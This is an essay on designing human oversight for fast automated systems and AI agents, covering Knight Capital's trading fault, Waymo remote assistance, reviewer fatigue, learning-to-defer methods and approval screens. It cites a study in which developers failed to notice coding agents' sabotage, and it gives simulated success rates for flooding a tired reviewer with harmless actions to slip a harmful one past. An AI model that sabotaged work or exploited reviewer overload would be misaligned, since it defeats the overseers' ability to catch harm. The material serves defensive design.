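A driver usually has to prevent one crash, but a faulty program can repeat its mistake until somebody stops it. If it takes r harmful actions a second, each causing harm h, and a person needs R seconds to stop it, the total harm is

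r × h × R

For example, an agent that wrongly issues ten $50 refunds a second would pay out $300,000 if its operator needed ten minutes to stop it.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, cost the firm more than $460 million. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

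The fault began with Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

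When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending new orders because it could not detect when it had bought or sold enough shares. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

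Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems had emailed a group of employees 97 warnings that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but they took far too long to understand the problem. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were also in an account that collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

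Knight's technicians searched for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so it started running there too, and the losses grew faster. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had capped the account at $2 million, but no software enforced the cap. If the unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss, without anyone needing to know about Power Peg. One of Knight's trading groups already used an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they reached a loss limit.

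The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could also have prevented the incident by finding the missed server.

### Who sets trading limits and who can lift them

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was adopted in 2010 and already required the main controls that Knight lacked. Under the rule, brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Exchanges have separate controls that cover the whole market.

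| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order check | The broker | An unusual price or size, or apparent duplicates | The broker |
| Capital limit | The broker | Total exposure above a preset amount | The broker |
| Kill switch | The trading firm or the exchange | A person or program detects faulty trading | Whoever operates the switch |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges, with SEC approval | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Nobody needs to, because it ends after a fixed time |

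A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. EU rules explicitly require algorithmic trading firms to have one. The US rule is less specific, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedures to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists such a control among its lessons for other brokers.

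Market-wide halts give people time to understand what is happening. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They would not have stopped Knight, because they depend on a fall in the whole market, which was fairly calm while Knight was buying some stocks and selling others. A limit on a system therefore has to be based on a measure of the kind of harm the system can cause.

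Brokers profit from trading but choose their own capital limits, so a broker could set a limit too high to ever take effect, or raise it whenever it would block trades. To prevent this, the US rule requires annual reviews and a certification by the chief executive. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a document stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and did not notice the mistake. In its reviews, the firm had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

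A company that uses AI agents could have the same conflict of interest. The team that wants an agent to finish its work should need approval from someone outside the team to raise the agent's spending limit, especially during an incident. Anyone who sees a problem should be able to stop the agent.

### Approving military decisions in seconds

Military forces often require a person to approve an attack, but that person may have very little time to judge it. The Financial Times column notes that AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets and shorten the "kill chain", the process of finding and attacking a target, from hours to minutes or even seconds. An officer who sees only the system's recommendation may not have time to find a reason to refuse it, even with the authority to do so.

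In air defence, the attacker largely determines how long a crew has to decide whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both people on board. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the jet's identification signal had not reached the battery. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They had to weigh the risk of killing friendly pilots against the risk of being hit themselves.

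Requiring the crew to take more time would not solve the problem, because a longer delay could be fatal if the missile is real. Commanders can decide in advance where the system may fire, at what kinds of object and during which hours. They can also keep friendly aircraft out of certain areas and give crews a second source of information about what is flying nearby. These measures leave a crew with fewer decisions to make in a minute.

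The attacker usually chooses when a planned attack on a building happens. If an AI system proposes targets faster than officers can check them, the military can slow down the attacks or assign more officers. Delay is risky when a target is about to move or attack, which is a reason to define urgent cases narrowly rather than review every target in seconds.

The column also cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the last person to approve an attack may absorb responsibility for a mistake, even if the process gave them no realistic chance to detect it.

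### Driverless taxis that stop and ask

Driverless taxis also face dangers that leave no time for a person to respond, but their designers divide the work differently. The car brakes and steers by itself, and a person at a remote centre answers its queries about ambiguous situations.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. The agents answer requests from the cars, usually within seconds, rather than watching them continuously. The car can reject an agent's advice, and in most cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.

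When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, for example, a remote agent could not have prevented the collision but could help afterwards. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the student, who reported minor injuries. The agent then called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb.

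The car also needs something safe to do if nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on seven companies, points out that this assumes a vehicle can reach such a condition without human help.

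A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco tested that assumption in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

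One agent for 43 cars may be enough when the cars need help at different times. But if 700 cars need help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car will wait about five minutes, even with all 70 agents responding. A company therefore has to plan for events that affect many cars together, such as a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move them in a particular order. An agent who helps one car at a time may not see that order.

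Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. That seems reasonable if the cars handle dark junctions well. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they do, though Waymo did not say how many involved human help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they employ enough people.

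The person who answers can also be wrong. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says there was no crash and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Investigators have not yet determined the cause.

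The car was safely stopped when it sent its query to a human agent, and the agent's answer led it to move. In the following weeks, all the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed it. Waiting behind a school bus takes a minute or two, while driving past it could kill a child. A better rule would keep the car stopped until the agent and the car's sensors both indicate that the signals are off. If they disagree, a second agent could check the signals.

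Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than remote advice does. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, but its agents give advice instead of steering. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, a limit that makes delays much less dangerous. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, compared with about 9 metres at 70 mph.

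### Five ways to limit a fast action

A designer can narrow what the system may do, slow it down, let it act in stages, make its actions reversible, or block them. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to delete 100,000 old customer records. The agent could finish in seconds, and a mistake could destroy records the company still needs.

The company can narrow the agent's permission so that it can delete only accounts that customers closed more than seven years ago. The database should enforce this, because the agent might not follow an instruction. A narrow limit works without anyone watching, but somebody has to know in advance which records are safe to delete.

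Slowing the agent to 100 deletions a minute gives an operator a chance to intervene. If the operator needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it can delete at most 1,000 records in that time. The whole job will take almost 17 hours. That is probably acceptable for old records, but slowing an emergency brake would defeat its purpose.

When an agent works in stages, people can catch mistakes while they are small. The agent might delete 50 records, wait for a person to check them, then delete 1,000 and wait again before deleting the rest. But the early stages can reveal a fault only if they include the conditions that trigger it. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this gave no warning because the orders that triggered the fault did not arrive until 1 August.

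Making the deletion reversible may be the best choice here. The agent can move the records to a holding area, and the database can erase them after 30 days. This increases T from seconds to a month, so a person can review the work afterwards. The agent must not have permission to empty the holding area, and the company has to check that privacy law lets it keep the records that long.

If none of these measures is good enough, the agent should not delete anything. It can instead list what it would delete, and a database administrator can check the list and do the deleting. The company saves less time than it hoped, but a faulty agent can produce only a bad list. Bainbridge set a similar limit for industrial processes that can fail within seconds.

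These measures work well together because each has gaps. A spending cap limits the total loss from a faulty agent but allows any single payment below the cap. Slowing the agent gives a person time to stop it, but only if someone is on duty. An automated checker like those for coding agents can examine each action, but it will miss some dangerous ones. The other measures then limit how much harm those actions can do.

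### When an automatic stop causes harm

Stopping is not always safe. In 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* describes a Waymo that froze in an Austin street and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route.

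During San Francisco's power cut, police had to help move Waymos at four or more junctions, and one city employee who called the company spent nearly an hour on hold. The company had saved its remote staff some work but made more for the emergency services. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) reported that Texas would require operators to have licences and emergency response plans.

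Stopping Knight's router would also have had a cost. The router normally handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and customers' genuine orders would have had to wait or go elsewhere. An automatic stop with a very low limit might have interrupted them often. Let p be the chance that a stop responds to a real fault, L the loss per minute if a faulty system keeps running, and C the cost per minute of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

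p × L > C

If only one alarm in 20 is real but a real fault costs $10 million a minute, stopping is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $500,000 a minute. Frequent false alarms can therefore be acceptable where a fault would be disastrous, although staff may be tempted to switch off a stop that interrupts them every day.

Designers can often reduce C by choosing a better safe state. A driverless car that pulls into a side street causes less trouble than one that stops in a traffic lane. A trading system can refuse new positions but still let staff sell the ones it has. An agent halfway through a transfer between two accounts should complete or reverse it before stopping, so that the money does not go missing from both.

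People nearby may also need a way to override the stop. Waymo lets emergency workers disengage the driving system and move a car themselves, an option it says they requested. This helps when a car is blocking an ambulance, but the company should still have enough staff to move its cars.

Restarting a system requires more knowledge than stopping it. Knight could have disconnected its router as soon as its positions passed a limit, without knowing what had caused the problem. Someone would have had to find the server with the missing code before the router could be safely reconnected. An automatic stop should therefore remain in place until a person has identified the fault or isolated the part of the system that caused it.

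## Dividing reviewers' time

An engineer who is working out why a trading system stopped cannot check refunds at the same time. Limits and automated checkers reduce the number of actions that need a person, but a few people still have to divide their time among the rest. At the invented company whose agent takes 2,000 actions a day, reviewing them all would take 16.7 hours, even at 30 seconds each. The company therefore has to choose which actions its reviewers check.

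### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the reviewer's catch rate, R the cost of the reviewer's time, and D the cost of the delay. A review is worthwhile when

p × L × c > R + D

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average. If reviewers often stop harmless actions by mistake, the company should add the cost of those mistakes to the right side.

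Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute and catches 70% of errors, and that delay costs nothing. The chances and losses in this table are invented:

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Average saving from review | Cost of review | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internal edit | 1% | $10 | $0.07 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | 0.5% | $40,000 | $140 | $5 | $28 |
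| Ordinary customer message | 2% | $20 | $0.28 | $2 | $0.14 |
| Message that makes a promise | 2% | $1,000 | $14 | $2 | $7 |
| Small refund | 2% | $50 | $0.70 | $3 | $0.23 |
| Large payment | 0.5% | $40,000 | $140 | $30 | $4.67 |

The company should review bank details, promises and large payments, and let the rest through. Its estimates can be rough, because an ordinary edit would have to be seven times as risky as estimated before it was worth checking.

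Reviewing each refund also fails the test, because three minutes of work saves only 70 cents on average. It still makes sense to scan the list for odd patterns at the end of the day, since one wrong refund can reveal a fault that affects many others. The scan would take a few minutes, compared with 54 minutes to review all 18 refunds.

Rare disasters can change how many edits are worth reviewing. If one edit in 100,000 destroyed data worth $1 million, the average saving from checking an edit would rise by $7. The company would then have reason to review all 1,900 edits, but removing the agent's permission to make destructive edits would be much cheaper.

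When there is too little time for every worthwhile review, the company should start with those that save the most per minute. Checking a payment saves ten times as much as checking a promise to a customer, but it takes 15 times as long. A reviewer with only ten minutes left would do better to check five promises than to get a third of the way through a payment review.

### How long cases wait

The cost of delay depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

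1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer could finish in an hour of steady work. If the service rate is 60 and 48 cases arrive each hour, a case takes an average of 5 minutes from arrival to completed review. If 57 arrive, the average is 20 minutes, so increasing arrivals by less than a fifth makes the delay four times as long. At 60 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

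The formula assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary at random, with many short and a few long. It also assumes that the queue has run long enough for its average length to settle.

Under the same assumptions, the share of cases that take longer than t hours is e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × t). If 48 actions arrived an hour and each had a 20-minute cancellation window, about 2% would go ahead before the reviewer had finished with them. At 57 an hour, the reviewer would be busy 95% of the time and the share would rise to 37%, so the cancellation window would no longer offer much protection.

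These assumptions often fail for AI agents. A fault can make many agents ask for help at once, as when the power cut in San Francisco stopped many driverless taxis. Putting very different jobs in one queue also causes problems. If the invented company's reviewer spends half an hour on a payment without checking messages, a customer message that arrives at the start will go out before anyone reads it. The reviewer should either pause the payment to check messages or have the software hold them until the payment is done.

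Reviewers can decide cases sooner by sharing a queue. If two reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 48 cases an hour, a case takes 5 minutes on average from arrival to decision. If they share one queue, the average falls to about 2.8 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both are competent to judge every case.

Each case sent for review delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay in a review rule for a system in which a language model answers questions and experts check some of the answers. The system sends an answer to an expert only if the expected harm from an error outweighs the combined burden of the review and the extra waiting. As the queue grows, an answer has to be more doubtful to be sent. In tests on medical questions, accounting for the delay made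 a difference once questions began to pile up, but not when experts could answer each one before the next arrived.

A company could apply the same idea by raising the threshold for review when its queue is long. It should do this only for actions that are safe to let through. If a long queue caused large payments to skip approval, a thief could get one through by first flooding the reviewer with harmless requests.

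### When more review lets more danger through

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. The chance that this reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

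Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 83 of them needed approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one sends so many harmless actions that the reviewer is tired when a dangerous one arrives. This was the result for C = 25:

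| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64% (the best threshold) | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

Reviewing everything therefore let through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than reviewing 64%.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says that the result follows directly from it. Real reviewers are also not perfect when fresh. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session.

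The decline Turan assumes may also be too steep. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. Turan assumes a reviewer loses the same 12 points in six reviews. If the decline were gentler, sending more actions to a person would remain worthwhile for much longer.

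The company could also add reviewers instead of reviewing fewer actions. By Turan's formula, three people who each reviewed a third of the 125 actions would miss only about 7% of the dangerous ones, if these were spread evenly. The company would have to pay all three, though.

Under the review rule, fatigue adds to the cost of each review. If each review lowers the catch rate by s, and the cases still waiting have a total expected loss of V, one more review adds about s × V in losses from errors missed later. The radiologists' decline gives s = 0.0012. At the invented company, each large payment has an expected loss of $200 before review, so V = $400 when two payments are waiting. Checking an edit before those payments would add about 48 cents to the edit's 50-cent review cost. Checking the payments first would avoid most of this extra cost.

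An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by flooding them with harmless actions. In Turan's simulation, when the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, a harmful action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. With a less cautious threshold that sent 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 harmless actions.

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions were risky. An AI model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because these differences come from instructions to an AI model, they are weak evidence of how much human reviewers would differ. A company can measure how much its own reviewers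 differ by having several of them judge the same 50 actions separately.

### Software that assigns cases to people

Learning to defer is a group of methods in which software learns from past decisions when to act by itself and when to pass a case to a person. The basic version gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right, the AI system or the person. If one expert is more likely to be right than the AI system and all the other experts on every case, this method sends that expert every case, which is more than one person could handle.

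*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for dividing cases when reviewers have limited time. One model estimates how likely an AI decision is to be right, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on that case. A program then divides a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

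Suppose Ana judges 95% of suspicious payments and 90% of refund claims correctly, while Ben judges 70% and 88% correctly. If each can take one case, Ana should take the payment and Ben the refund claim, even though Ana is better at both, because Ben is almost as good as Ana at refund claims but much worse at payments.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts for bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each simulated analyst. A company with three reviewers and a new agent will have far fewer, so it may do better with a simple rule, such as sending all changes to bank details to the reviewer who knows the suppliers.

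DeCCaF keeps analysts within workload limits but treats an analyst's skill as constant through the day. FALCON, the method by Zhang and colleagues, also tracks how many cases each person has already handled. It assumes people improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse. FALCON may therefore give a difficult case to a fresh reviewer but decide a similar one itself when the reviewer is tired.

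The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, using simulated people. They averaged accuracy over every division of work between AI and people, from all AI to all human. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. On one set, where all methods were trained for the conditions tested, its lead was 5 points when the simulated people tired quickly but only 0.8 when they stayed accurate. Tracking fatigue is therefore most useful in jobs where people tire fast.

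FALCON's simulated people do not recover during a session, and every case tires them equally. A real reviewer may be less tired after lunch, and may find one confusing contract more tiring than 20 simple refunds. It can also be risky to give hard cases to software when the only reviewer is tired. If a large payment can wait until morning, waiting is usually safer.

All these methods rely on an estimate of how often the AI system is wrong, and the only evidence for that estimate may be the cases that people check. If a system happens to do well on its first ten refund claims and then stops sending them for review, nobody will discover that it gets many of the later ones wrong. The method by Saketos and colleagues reduces this risk by using an error rate at the high end of what the evidence allows, so people review more cases at the start and fewer as evidence accumulates. A simpler protection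 is to keep reviewing a small random sample of every kind of action.

### A trial of reading riskier mammograms twice

The strongest evidence for giving riskier cases more human attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system helped determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

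*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For the 1% with the highest risk, the researchers told radiologists to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI finding was obviously false.

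The AI system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with risk scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid the marks, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of the reading. This let them form their own view of the image first.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
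| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | – |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Yes |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | No |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

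The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that this 12% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists can safely do much less reading, but it does not prove that the new procedure reduces interval cancers.

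*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the difference in cancers found at screening was not yet statistically significant after the first 80,033 women (p = 0.052).

Most of the saving in work came from having one radiologist instead of two read the lower-risk mammograms. It is less clear why the radiologists found more cancers, because they also had the AI system's scores and marks, and the trial did not test allocation separately. Removing the second reader from low-risk mammograms cannot by itself find more cancers, so the scores and marks probably account for much of the increase.

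A risk score can also miss the cases that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the AI version from the Swedish trial on Norwegian data. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish procedure, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, but the share for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5%.

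In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A company that lets low-risk edits through with no human review goes further than the trial did, so it needs other protection, such as limits and random samples, against errors its risk score misses.

Scores may also shift when a system is used in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that researchers ran at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The scores differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers would have had to reset the threshold. Even a small shift could give busy reviewers a much longer queue.

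### How many agents one person can supervise

Someone who supervises several AI agents has to divide attention between whole tasks as well as individual actions. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand what the robot is doing and give it new instructions. The number of robots that one person can keep working, called fan-out, is

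(interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

If each agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise at most (3 + 12) / 3 = 5 agents. By the time the person has dealt with the fifth, the first needs attention again.

In practice, the number is lower, partly because two agents may need help at the same time. This would happen often if the times varied randomly around averages of 12 and 3 minutes. With five agents, each request would then take nearly 7 minutes on average, including the wait, and only about three agents would be working at any moment.

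Interaction time also grows with the number of agents. The person has to choose which one to help, remember or find out what it was doing, plan the next step and explain it to the agent. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If switching among five agents raises interaction time from 3 minutes to 5, the formula gives only 3.4 agents.

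Software can choose which agent a reviewer should look at next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard the camera with the most movement. In a storm, the guard would keep seeing trees waving in the car park. Likewise, a screen that always lists the agent with the most errors first could keep sending a developer to a hopeless task while another agent deletes the wrong files unnoticed.

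Recent studies of developers find numbers close to these estimates. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft Research. Most ran two to four coding agents at once, and three was the most common number. One handed small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. Participants missed requests for input, forgot which agent was doing what, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

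Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan tasks that can run side by side, records what each agent does, and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with the tool and with their usual set-up:

| Measure | Usual set-up | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
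| Developers who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

With the tool, developers completed tasks 63% faster, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool made it easier to keep agents busy, but that does not ensure their work is right.

As a measure of oversight, fan-out has the same weakness. Neglect time ends when an agent stops making good progress, but an agent can leak a password while making good progress. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads, so a person could not read everything written by even one agent that wrote continuously. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by the agent.

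A manager who wants oversight as well as output should therefore count the time needed to check the work as interaction time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents when they configure them and plan the task, and continue by repeatedly checking the results. Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes, and its developer needs 5 minutes to give instructions and 10 to check the result properly. One person can then supervise three such agents, or run seven without checking their work.

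## Showing the reviewer what the system did

A developer with ten minutes to check an agent's result can easily spend most of that time finding out what the agent did. What the screen shows therefore affects how long a review takes and which errors the reviewer can catch. More information does not always help, because people miss small errors in long records, and a persuasive explanation can lead them to accept a wrong answer.

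### What belongs on an approval screen

The same command can have very different effects in different projects. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, and a file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The approval request looks the same in both because it shows only the command.

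The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to ask five questions before they approve a command:

- Which exact files, account or computer does it touch?
- Does it rely on a broad pattern that could match more than intended?
- Can someone reverse it?
- Could it print a password or other credential?
- Could a read-only command get the same information?

A user who receives a hundred requests a day will not work out the answers to these five questions each time, but software could show most of the answers on the screen.

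Suppose the invented company's agent reads an email from a supplier and wants to change the supplier's bank details. A bare request might read "Allow update_supplier(id=2207)?" A full request for the same change would look more like this:

| What the reviewer needs | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | Payments to Hartwell Paper will go to the account ending 4471 instead of the one ending 9020 |
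| Target | Supplier 2207, Hartwell Paper; next payment $40,000, on Friday |
| What the user asked for | "Deal with this week's supplier emails" |
| Assumption | The email about the new account came from Hartwell Paper |
| Evidence | Links to the email and to the signed contract, which gives the account ending 9020 |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has confirmed the change by phone, and the company has no earlier emails from this address |
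| How to undo it | Finance staff can restore the old account until the payment leaves at 4 p.m. on Friday; after that, the money is probably lost |

The reviewer can see within seconds from the full request that somebody needs to phone the supplier. If they had only the bare request, they would have to find the supplier record, the email and the contract before they could judge the change.

The screen should show the user's exact words because people compare an action with what they asked for. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* were more willing to grant permission when the two matched. But a request as vague as "deal with this week's supplier emails" matches almost anything, and showing it lets the reviewer notice that nobody specifically asked for new bank details. If one agent passes work to another, the screen should also name the person whose authority the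 agent is using. Surapani and colleagues want software to determine this for every action.

The company's own software should use its records to fill in the effect, the target and the deadline, because a fraudulent email could have misled the agent. Only the agent can list the assumptions it made, so the screen should label them as the agent's account.

Wu, Chen and colleagues' checker, which tries out each command before approving it, already produces part of such a screen. It reports lasting changes to files, attempted network connections and any reading of protected files. In one case, a script meant to check which outside packages a project needed also read a credentials file and tried to connect to the internet. The report was 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 165 for the raw log. Reports also include the number of events left out, so that a reviewer does not mistake a gap for a clean result.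 The researchers tested these reports with an AI checker, not with people, but a person would need much the same facts.

### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

A change to one record fits on a single screen, but an agent that researches a question may take dozens of steps. Its software usually shows the user a trace, a record of the agent's plan, steps and sources. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find errors with such traces. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files.

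In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and used its ordinary trace, which lists every step with text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In another task, the trace recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, although the cart in the browser showed only two.

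Participants called the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts about the agent's work but did not follow up on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

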